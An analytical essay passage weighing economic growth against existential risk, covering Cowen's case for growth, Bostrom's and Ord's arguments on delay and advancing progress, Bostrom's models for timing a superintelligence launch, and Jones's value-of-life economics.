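In Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, Cowen said that high-quality institutions are the best recipe for both growth and stability, and that improving them serves both goals in most real cases. He had no solution for cases where growth and stability conflict. He would refuse a double-or-nothing bet on the galaxy at 51 to 49 odds, despite its slightly positive expected value, because he gives extinction special weight.

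Cowen's point about institutions is sensible and should reassure anyone choosing between, say, honest courts and corrupt ones, but it doesn't help a government decide how quickly to allow a technology that is both profitable and dangerous. Giving extinction special weight strengthens the objection, since it favors safety even more than a plain expected-value calculation would.

Wiblin asked why Cowen focused on the growth rate rather than on making sure it never falls to zero. Cowen replied that poor societies get conquered, and that an America without growth could not protect its allies or pay for defenses against asteroids. Wiblin objected that this justifies enough growth rather than as much as possible, and that raising the rate from 4 percent to 8 might not make anyone safer. Cowen thought the question academic because the American economy was growing at 2.7 percent in a strong recovery,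 which seemed to him nowhere near dangerously fast.

Early drafts of the book had much more about existential risk. Cowen cut those parts after Richard Posner and others wrote books on the subject. He told Wiblin that he still endorsed most of what effective altruists say about existential risk, but he thought growth was more underrated.

### A civilization that lasts centuries

Cowen's deeper reason for favoring growth is that he doesn't expect civilization to last very long. In a 2020 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that his argument works only if the time horizon is neither too long nor too short. If civilization might last for millions of years, we should care only about safety, and if it will end soon, growth has no time to compound. He recalled estimating, half jokingly, that we have another 700 or 800 years.

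Cowen's reason is that a major war, though unlikely in any one year, will happen over enough years, and weapons will get cheaper. He asked what the world will be like when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. He jokes that he'll go to Mars once they fill up Nevada, and he doesn't expect people to escape by settling other planets.

How the value of faster growth compares with that of safety depends on how long civilization could last, as a rough calculation shows. It assumes that life can become twice as good, as Cowen guesses, and that wellbeing rises in a straight line to that ceiling, over 500 years at 2 percent growth or 400 years at 2.5 percent. During the climb, people fall short of the ceiling by an average of half of today's wellbeing, so reaching it 100 years sooner is worth 50 years of life at today's standard if the population is constant. That gain is the same however long civilization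 continues afterwards, but surviving a danger today is worth the whole future, so its value rises with the length of that future. The table gives the increase in the chance of survival that would be worth as much as the faster growth.

| Civilization lasts, if it survives today's danger | Increase in survival chance worth as much as faster growth |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.2 percentage points |
| 400 years | 7.1 points |
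| 750 years | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 years | 0.25 points |
| 1 million years | 0.0025 points |

The case for prioritizing growth over reducing existential risk is strongest when the horizon is a few centuries, so Cowen's 700 or 800 years is close to ideal for his argument. Even over that horizon, removing a quarter of the one-in-six existential risk that Ord estimates for this century would be worth slightly more than raising growth by a quarter for four hundred years. Over a million years, improving the odds of survival by one in 40,000 would be worth as much as that extra growth. According to the Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, a summary of a seminar Cowen gave, he said that existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales, and that his model suits people who expect humanity to have a more modest span.

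He has not been consistent about how long civilization will last. He told Wiblin that there is at least a 10 percent chance of a collapse into violent poverty within a thousand years. If the chance were exactly 10 percent and the yearly risk stayed constant, civilization's expected lifespan would be about 9,500 years. In the same interview he said that growth would still dominate the moral calculation if everything ended in 10,000 years. On the figures above, this is true only if nobody can improve the odds of survival by a quarter of a percentage point.

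Critics also reply that Cowen can't be sure. The blogger behind Applied Divinity Studies, in a review excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Moral Foundations of Progress* (2021), imagined someone who is 99 percent confident that humanity will be gone within a thousand years but sees a 1 percent chance that it will last a million. Humanity's expected future is then about 11,000 years, and more than 90 percent of that comes from the unlikely case. Cowen regards such arguments as versions of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward overrides everything else. He thinks we need a way of deciding that works for humans on Earth.

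Ignoring tiny probabilities may be reasonable, but 1 percent isn't tiny. Cowen also relies on expected value when it favors growth. He told Wiblin that even if there is a 37 percent chance that pessimists are right and history will run backwards, the expected-value calculation still favors progress, because much more is at stake if progress is possible. The same reasoning should make him take a long future seriously. Allies such as Crawford, who hope for a much longer future, can't use his defense at all.

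Preventing war would also lengthen the horizon. In the example, halving the yearly danger would stretch 750 years to 1,500 and add 1,500 years of life at today's standard, thirty times as much as the faster growth would add. Wiblin suggested that Cowen's top priority should therefore be helping countries cooperate. Cowen agreed that nuclear weapons are always the number one issue, but said he didn't know what a person who wanted to reduce the danger should do, whereas most people can do something for growth. He repeated the point to Patel in 2022, arguing that few good ways to reduce existential risk differ much from supporting science and growing the economy.

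Cowen's best defense is this practical claim that nobody can do much about the great risks. If that is true, a person may as well work on growth, even if civilization could last a million years. But *Stubborn Attachments* does little to establish the claim. The defense also has to allow for the possibility that growth makes these risks worse, since the cheap, powerful weapons that Cowen expects to end civilization are a product of technological progress.

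## What a year of faster progress does to the whole future

If civilization could last for millions of years, the case for safety outweighs Cowen's case for growth. But a long future also seems to be a reason to hurry, because every year of delay is a year without a much larger and better civilization. On the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never be born, that loss is enormous.

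### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the loss from delay. It assumes that an advanced civilization could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars, so if ten billion people could live around each one, it could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lives about a century, every second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer people ever live.

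The number is far larger if people could live as computer simulations. Bostrom estimated that a civilization could get 10^42 calculations a second out of each star, and that a human mind needs about 10^17. This gives

$$\frac{10^{13}\times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

minds running at once, or about 10^29 lives lost for each second of delay. Bostrom said that the exact figures don't matter, only that they are huge.

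A utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, might conclude that nothing is more important than speed. Bostrom concluded the opposite. Suppose the galactic civilization would last T years, all equally valuable, and that humanity has a probability p of ever founding it. A delay of d years then costs, in expectation, pd years of that civilization, while one more percentage point of survival gains 0.01T years. The two are equal when

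$$d = \frac{0.01\,T}{p}$$

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion and p is close to 1, an extra percentage point of survival probability is worth a delay of ten million years, and if p is lower it is worth even more. Realistic policies might delay technology by years or decades, so Bostrom thought that even a slight effect on survival would outweigh any effect on timing. The trillions of lives per second multiply both sides of the comparison, so they cancel out, and the result depends on how long the future lasts.

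Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up however many there are, and that it doesn't shrink with time. He thought he could relax the last two somewhat. For instance, if diversity is also valuable and doesn't keep growing with the population, the conclusion still holds as long as a significant part of what we value does add up. The conclusion depends much more on the future being very long. If the risk of civilization ending were a constant 0.1 percent a year, civilization would last another thousand years on average, and raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of only about ten years.

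### A delay of ten thousand years

Crawford thought this reasoning proved too much. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, a discussion he started in 2021, he asked whether a 0.001 percent reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of 10,000 years. Bostrom's formula implies that it would. Crawford called this a Pascal's mugging, a version of Pascal's wager in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a vast reward in return. He asked whether any sacrifice would be too great. If faster progress could end poverty a century sooner, he argued, failing to speed it up would be close to a global catastrophe.

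Several people replied that the achievable reductions aren't minute. An AI safety researcher guessed that the whole AI safety community might remove about three percentage points of risk. Crawford answered that he meant the difference a particular program could make, which is much smaller. But single contributions to most good causes make little difference. One donation to a referendum campaign, for example, almost certainly won't decide the result. Another commenter pointed out that progress studies has the same problem, since one advocate can at best raise world growth by a tiny fraction, which then has to compound for centuries.

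Others said they wouldn't accept unlimited sacrifices by people now alive, and that nobody was proposing to halt technology anyway. The world spends around 2 percent of its income on research and development and almost nothing on existential risk, so they thought the next dollar would do more good if spent on existential risk. One person would accept the 10,000 years in the abstract but doubted that anybody could recognize a 0.001 percent reduction, since someone seeking a billion dollars for a decent plan could probably persuade him that it had at least that much chance of working.

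These are good answers about how to spend the next dollar, but anyone who accepts Bostrom's premises must still accept that cutting extinction risk by 0.001 percentage points is worth a 10,000-year delay. A better answer is that waiting is dangerous too. Ord's estimate of the natural risk, one in ten thousand per century, is about one in a million per year. If a civilization spread over many stars would escape that risk, a 10,000-year delay would add about 1 percentage point to the chance of extinction, a thousand times the risk it was supposed to remove. On these figures, a reduction of 0.001 percentage points is worth a delay of about ten years, and a reduction of a full percentage point is worth about 10,000 years, even before we count the dangers that people create. Bostrom's figure of ten million years for a full percentage point therefore applies only if the delay itself adds no risk.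 His conclusion still holds, because 10,000 years is much longer than any delay a government is likely to cause.

### Skipping a year

In his calculations, Bostrom also assumes that people who reach the stars a year sooner get an extra year there. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), asks what happens if the end comes a year sooner as well. He imagines a burst of progress that leaves everything a year ahead of where it would have been, including science, the economy, population and moral norms. No real policy could advance all of these together, but the simple case shows that the usual argument for progress depends on the end not coming sooner too.

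Suppose humanity has ten years left. The first is worth 1, and each later year is worth 1 more than the one before. Now suppose progress jumps ahead, so people skip the first year and begin with the second.

| | Value of each calendar year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 55 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 65 |
| A year ahead, end a year sooner | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 0 | 54 |

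If the end date stays the same, humanity loses a year worth 1 and gains a year worth 11. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses the year worth 1 and gains nothing, even though each of the first nine years is better than it would have been. Ord compares this to an album that keeps improving. If you skip an early track, you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer good song.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, works this out for futures of any shape. If the present is worth v_now a year and the final period v_end a year, then moving everything forward by a short time Δt changes the total value by about

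$$(v_{\text{end}} - v_{\text{now}})\,\Delta t \;\;\text{(fixed end)} \qquad\qquad -\,v_{\text{now}}\,\Delta t \;\;\text{(end moves too)}$$

The years in between cancel out because they happen either way. As in the earlier comparison with faster growth, a longer future therefore makes survival more valuable but not a year's advance, unless the extra time lets humanity reach a higher level. If humanity could expect a million years, most of them at a high level, a year's advance that didn't change when humanity ended would be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier, since moving the whole world forward by a year might take a year's work by everyone alive.

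Cowen wants a permanently higher growth rate, not just a single year's lead, so the possible gain and the possible loss are both larger. If the ten-year future ran at double speed, with half a year at each level, its total would be 105 if it still ended after ten years and 27.5 if it ended after five. Ord also warns that what looks like a permanent speed-up may only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so he thinks an earlier start would probably have given humanity a lead but not a lasting increase in speed.

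The third row is a loss only if we judge that the present year is good on balance and that an additional good year makes the future better. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in human life would be glad to skip the present year. Someone who cared only about the average year would prefer the shorter future, because its nine years average 6, while the original ten average 5.5. That seems a poor standard, because it would also favor removing any good year that was below average.

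### Fixed and moving endings

Economists call an end date exogenous if something other than human activity sets it, and endogenous if it depends on what people do. Ord's exogenous endings are the burning out of the sun and natural catastrophes such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption. His endogenous endings are running out of resources too early, a slow decline under accumulated bureaucracy or decadence, and man-made catastrophes such as nuclear war. The simplest endogenous example is a weapon that is bound to kill everyone soon after its invention. Instead of extinction, the ending could be a permanent world tyranny that made life worse than it is today, and we would then ask whether progress brought forward the date it took power.

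The resource case is less clear than the others. MacAskill objected that a civilization's value may come from using up a fixed stock of resources rather than from each year it lasts. Using the resources faster would then leave the total value unchanged. In the example above, the total would still be 55 units if people used up the resources in five years.

Ord doesn't try to say which sort of ending is more likely, and he says explicitly that he isn't arguing that faster progress is bad. He describes himself as a natural optimist and an advocate of progress. Historians have shown in great detail how progress improved people's lives, but he is troubled that none of this evidence shows whether progress will also bring the end forward. He is right, and this is awkward for progress studies, which relies so heavily on history.

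### The odds that favor speed

Progress has a good reply, and Ord supplies it himself in a footnote. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10 percent chance that the end date is fixed is enough to make faster progress worthwhile. To see why, let q be the chance of a fixed end. The expected gain from a year's advance is

$$q\,(v_{\text{end}} - v_{\text{now}}) - (1-q)\,v_{\text{now}} = q\,v_{\text{end}} - v_{\text{now}}$$

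which is positive when q is greater than v_now divided by v_end. The most that humanity can lose is one year like the present, while the possible gain has no obvious limit.

The strength of this reply depends on how good life can get. With Bostrom's 10^23 people, the final years would be worth more than ten trillion times as much as ours, so a one-in-ten-trillion chance of a fixed end would be enough for a year's advance to do more good than harm. But Crawford distrusts this kind of argument. Cowen guessed that life could become about twice as good. With a constant population, the chance of a fixed end would then have to be above 50 percent. If faster progress brings forward the cheap weapons that Cowen expects to end civilization, then by his own guesses a year's advance does more harm than good.

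A blog post, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, adds that self-inflicted endings and endings fixed by nature probably belong to very different worlds. A civilization that destroys itself has probably done so early, while most people still lived on one planet and governed themselves badly. One that lasts until a natural end has probably spread widely and become wiser. The post concludes that most of the value lies in worlds with a fixed end, so we should favor faster progress if both kinds of ending are equally likely. It concedes that slowing down would be better if self-inflicted endings were 15 times as likely and the worlds with a fixed end were only 10 times as valuable.

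This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the wrong comparison. A world may be more valuable simply because it lasts longer, and extra length doesn't make a year's advance more valuable. We should instead compare the last years of such a world with the present. The argument also strengthens the case for safety, because the better those worlds are, the more it matters that humanity survives to reach them.

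All these calculations assume that progress changes only when humanity ends. If faster progress made a disaster more likely, humanity could lose far more than one year like the present. But if skipping a year also meant skipping that year's danger, faster progress could be good even though every later danger came sooner. Ord also considers whether progress could lengthen the future by protecting people from natural threats. He would be delighted if somebody could make that case, but he points out that the natural risk is small and that progress seems to have created larger risks.

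### What impatience hides

Ord offers two reasons why economists had overlooked the problem. One is that many of their models assume progress goes on forever, so there is always another, better year to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money and looks sound as long as you ignore what happens to the last ones.

Many models also include pure time preference. In the third row of the table, each of the first nine years is better by 1 and the last is worse by 10, for a net loss of 1. If we discount wellbeing by 5 percent a year, the gains are worth about 7.5 today and the loss only about 6.4, so the shorter future now looks better. Any discount rate above roughly 2 percent has this effect, even though the people in the last year lose just as much.

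In an online forum thread asking for *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, one commenter's first reaction was that Ord seemed to assume a zero discount rate. He does, as does anyone who follows Cowen and Parfit in rejecting pure time preference. An advocate of progress could defend speed by accepting pure time preference. As Ord points out, the argument would then be for benefiting people today by making future people worse off, which is very different from the usual claim that progress benefits future generations.

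### Progress and stasis

Ord compares progress now with the same progress a little later, not with no progress at all. If humanity in the ten-year example stayed at the first level, the total would be 10, compared with 54 in the worst row of the table. A stagnant world would have to last more than 54 years to do better. So progress may be well worth having even if it eventually destroys us, and worth protecting if it is as fragile as Crawford believes.

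People who mainly fear that progress will stop can therefore accept Ord's whole argument. But even if progress is better than stasis, it doesn't follow that more research or higher productivity this year is good. Defining progress as only those changes that improve the future would make it good by definition, but a government would still have to find out which research counts. Ord suggests that if faster progress in all areas turns out to be harmful, its advocates should try to speed up only some kinds, perhaps moral and institutional progress, and might even have to favor delaying science and technology.

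## What delay costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom accepted long delays because they hardly shorten a future of billions of years, but many people now alive would die during such delays. Those deaths matter a great deal on a person-affecting view, and advocates of speed argue that caution also causes deaths.

The daily figure is an upper limit, because faster medical progress would save only some of these people. If a new treatment could prevent one death in a hundred, getting it a year sooner would save about 620,000 people. The credibility of that estimate depends on whether the treatment exists.

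### Treatments that exist and treatments that don't

We can sometimes estimate how many people died because of a delay. In 1992, Joseph Lau and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine on 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in heart attack patients. They combined the results in chronological order. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the combined results already showed that streptokinase cut the odds of death by about a quarter. Researchers ran 25 more trials with over 34,000 patients, which hardly changed the estimate, and most doctors did not adopt the drug until the late 1980s. In one of the largest trials, streptokinase lowered the share of patients who died from heart and circulatory causes within five weeks from 12 percent to about 9. At that rate, each year of delay led to nearly 3,000 deaths for every 100,000 patients who could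 have had the drug that year.

Even this calculation relies on hindsight, since it starts from a drug that turned out to work. More caution would have saved lives with encainide and flecainide, which doctors also gave heart attack survivors in the 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats. When researchers later tested the two drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

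Blaming deaths on the lack of a technology nobody has built is much more speculative. We have to guess whether it is possible, when it would otherwise have come, and how many people it would save or kill. Suppose there is an even chance that the treatment in the first example is possible, and an even chance that a proposed regulation would delay it by a year. The expected number of deaths from the regulation is then about 155,000 instead of 620,000, before we count any harm the regulation prevents.

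### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the death-toll argument to superintelligence, a highly speculative technology that might cure every disease and reverse aging, or might kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that it could equally be said that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Other writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, shared the abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

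The first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average living person has 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent.

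The general version uses the yearly death rate before the launch, m₀, and after a successful one, m₁, along with the quality of life before and after, q₀ and q₁. Launching now gives people more good years on average if

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

With a death rate of 1/40 before and 1/1,400 after, and no change in quality of life, this again gives a limit of 97 percent. If life also became twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 percent. The length of the extra life matters far more than its quality. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

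### Waiting for safer AI

Few people want to choose between now and never, so Bostrom's next model lets safety research lower the risk while people go on dying. Let p₀ be the risk of a launch today and r the rate at which research reduces it. If the launch comes after t years, average remaining life is

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\,\big(1-p_0e^{-rt}\big)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the life people enjoy while they wait. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

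$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

and launch at once if it is already lower. The table gives this threshold and some of Bostrom's best delays.

| Risk falls each year by | Launch once risk is below | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
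| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor launching early. If research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, halving a 50 percent risk takes 69 years, by which time more than four-fifths of the people in the model have died. At 90 percent a year, the same risk falls to half a percent in two years, and waiting longer could reduce it very little. Long delays are favored at rates in between, where research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but still takes years.

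However, the model overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, so an average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5 percent of people, about 200 million, die each year. The actual number is 62 million, because most people now alive are fairly young and most of their deaths are decades away. The risk level at which people should stop waiting depends on the death rate at the time. If risk falls by 10 percent a year, using the real death rate of about three-quarters of a percent lowers that level from 19 percent to about 6 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is then roughly ten years instead of eight months.

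### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom goes on to add three complications, one on top of another, with the following effects.

| Model | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | none |
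| Risk aversion as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting favors waiting because most of the years to be gained lie centuries ahead. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

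A better life after the launch favors hurrying, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people should wait whenever the risk is above 34 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, because waiting improves their chance of getting it. If the gap in quality is large enough, discounting favors hurrying instead of waiting, since an impatient person wants the better life soon.

Risk aversion matters because a person's first extra decade may be worth more to them than their hundredth. Bostrom models this with a curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics research. This is mild enough that a person would accept a coin flip between immediate death and 2.6 times their remaining (discounted) life. If the risk started at 50 percent and fell by 10 percent a year, they would launch when the chance of killing everyone was still 21 percent. The economist Chad Jones also found that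 people should tolerate far more AI risk if AI lowers death rates.

Old and young people have conflicting interests in the launch date, which averages hide. A sick 80-year-old may not survive a ten-year wait, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will and has more to lose from a failed launch. Poor and miserable people also have less to lose than comfortable people. Many ethical theories give extra weight to helping the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this makes the best launch date earlier.

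He considers the reply that people who have reached seventy have already had a full life, a view that would favor the young and longer delays. He thinks this reply confuses age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to live, but it doesn't measure how much risk to their grandchildren they would accept.

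### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress that then fades. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, 5 or 10 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that.

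Time for research is then most valuable just after AGI arrives. Suppose AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 20 percent risk, and research lowers that risk by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. The best pause after its arrival is about nine months, which brings the risk at launch to about 9 percent. If developers could have AGI immediately, they should take it, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 10 percent, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. On these assumptions, the five years of earlier research achieve very little.

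This is why he recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before releasing it widely. The pause should also depend on test results. In one scenario, imperfect safety tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and reduce the average risk at launch from 15 percent to 11.5 percent.

Saving a pause for when it will do the most good is sensible. But Bostrom assumed the burst of progress rather than measuring it, and without that burst there is much less reason to hurry. A pause just before release would also come when competitors are most eager to overtake. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up, but he estimates any current lead at a few months.

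Bostrom is wary of government-imposed pauses, and more so of a worldwide ban. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Hardware may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A temporary halt could become permanent, or could need so much policing that it leads to tyranny. These outcomes are all possible, but he gives no probabilities for them, and racing could also cause several of them. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

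### Are the medical gains realistic?

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the web forum LessWrong, several readers complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. He agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and said he had picked it to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that in the versions with discounting and risk aversion, even a lifespan of a billion years would not always justify launching at once.

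Other readers doubted that everyone would get the treatment. If only one person in ten did and the rest still had 40 years left, the average would be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to 77 percent. The model also assumes that death rates drop on the day the AI is launched, although Bostrom says breakthroughs from slightly weaker AI would need long clinical trials and time to spread.

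The most useful criticism was that medicine might overcome aging without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for safer AI. But he never estimates how likely this is. When a reader pressed him, he replied that progress against aging has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That seems a good reason to use such AI to work on aging first.

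### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom leaves out future generations, although his earlier work made them central to the study of existential risk. He says he is examining one moral view, which he might accept as part of the truth but not the whole of it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that by this reasoning any earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but Habryka pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether they exist at all.

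Small concessions to future people make the best delay much longer. One reader recalculated the simple timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the chance of extinction falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The best delay was at least four years in every case the reader tested.

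Living people may also want things that a count of healthy years omits. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit mentioned happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom answered that concern for children favors delay but concern for aging parents favors speed, so the two might roughly cancel. He said the wish for the world to survive belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put off and might never write. This is his weakest reply, because people alive now have that wish. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short commentary, lists that wish as one of the paper's two biggest omissions. The other is the possibility of outcomes worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by one's political enemies.

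The strength of this wish is uncertain. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not at first judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. But the wish need not be very strong to change the results, since a willingness to give up a tenth of one's expected life is enough.

### Who consents to the operation?

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, but launching superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, but he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He expects that most people would think it insane to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would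 accept in return for a thousand years of life.

Häggström also calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and abstract. But he also writes, without that restriction, that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and readers will remember the analogy better than the caveats.

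Kulveit had made a similar point about consent, that the analysis leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyze the tradeoffs. He added that the processes that settle the matter probably won't be the most legitimate ones, so it is useful to know which way to nudge them. The first part is fair, but the second is less reassuring given who is likely to be in charge. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. Many political leaders are old, so on Bostrom's figures they personally have the most to gain from an early launch.

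## How much extinction risk higher living standards can justify

Most of the gain in Bostrom's calculations comes from longer lives. Advocates of growth more often promise wealth, and it is less obvious how much extinction risk that justifies. Eli Dourado asked Cowen roughly this question, describing a gamble that would either triple the world's wealth or destroy civilization, and Cowen gave no figure. Economists can work out a figure because people often trade small risks of death for money.

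### What a year of life is worth

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from choices such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs and how much more drivers pay for safer cars. In the United States, it is about $10 million. Jones (2025), arguing for more spending on AI safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, explains that this means a typical American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying.

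A 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so each year is worth around $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption, the figure Jones (2023) uses throughout *The A.I. Dilemma*.

This multiple probably rises as people get richer. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) argues that a richer and older person would get more from an extra year of life than from a third car or another television. Extra goods soon lose their appeal, while an extra year gives people more time to enjoy everything they already have. Hall and Jones think this is why health care's share of American spending rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. They respond to the usual explanation, expensive new treatments, by arguing that nobody has to invent or buy a treatment just because it is possible.

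How fast the multiple rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Jones counts death as zero and gives a year of life at consumption c the utility

$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

or ū + log c when γ is 1. The constant ū makes life better than death. Dividing u(c) by c times the value of a little more consumption, u′(c), gives the multiple, v(c). If average American consumption today is 1 and the multiple is 6, then:

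| γ | Utility of a year, u(c) | Multiple, v(c) | Utility with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 6 + log c | infinite |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7c − 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 6.5 |

Today's utility is 6 in every row. Tripling everyone's consumption raises it to 7.1 if γ is 1, which would justify at most a 15 percent chance of losing everything. The limit falls to 10 percent if γ is 2 and 7 percent if γ is 3. Dourado's 50 percent is far too high for all three values. The choice of γ matters much more when the gains are very large. For a thousandfold increase in consumption, the limit is 54 percent if γ is 1 but only 14 percent if γ is 2.

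### Research as Russian roulette

The same reasoning applies to research in general. In the simplest model of Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, which the Journal of Political Economy published in 2016, each generation decides whether to do research. With a small probability π the research kills them. Otherwise it raises their consumption by a fraction ḡ. Research is worth the risk when, approximately,

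$$\bar g > \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,v(c)$$

If γ is 1 or more, v(c) keeps rising while everything else stays the same, so people eventually become rich enough to stop playing. If γ is below 1, they may keep playing forever, in which case extinction will eventually happen if that is the disaster they are risking.

Jones gets a less drastic result when research can also save lives. Scientists then move from consumer goods into medicine and safety, and consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than it could, perhaps at 1 percent a year instead of 4. This happens when γ is greater than 1 + β, where β is the percentage by which death rates fall for each extra 1 percent of health spending. In American data, β is between about 0.1 and 0.3, so a γ above 1.3 is enough. Health's share of American research spending did rise, from about 7 percent in 1960 to 25 percent in 2007, though Jones acknowledges that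 the rise could have other causes.

The evidence on γ is mixed. Studies of investment and work usually put it above 1, and often above 1.5, but some studies of how people spread their spending over time imply a value below 1. Two studies that followed the value of life over time found that it grew about twice as fast as income, which suggests a γ of around 2. A review of many studies found that it grew more slowly than income, which is too slow even for a γ of 1. Nobody has studied people fifty times richer than today's Americans, although the answer for transformative technologies depends on γ at such incomes.

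### When to stop using a dangerous technology

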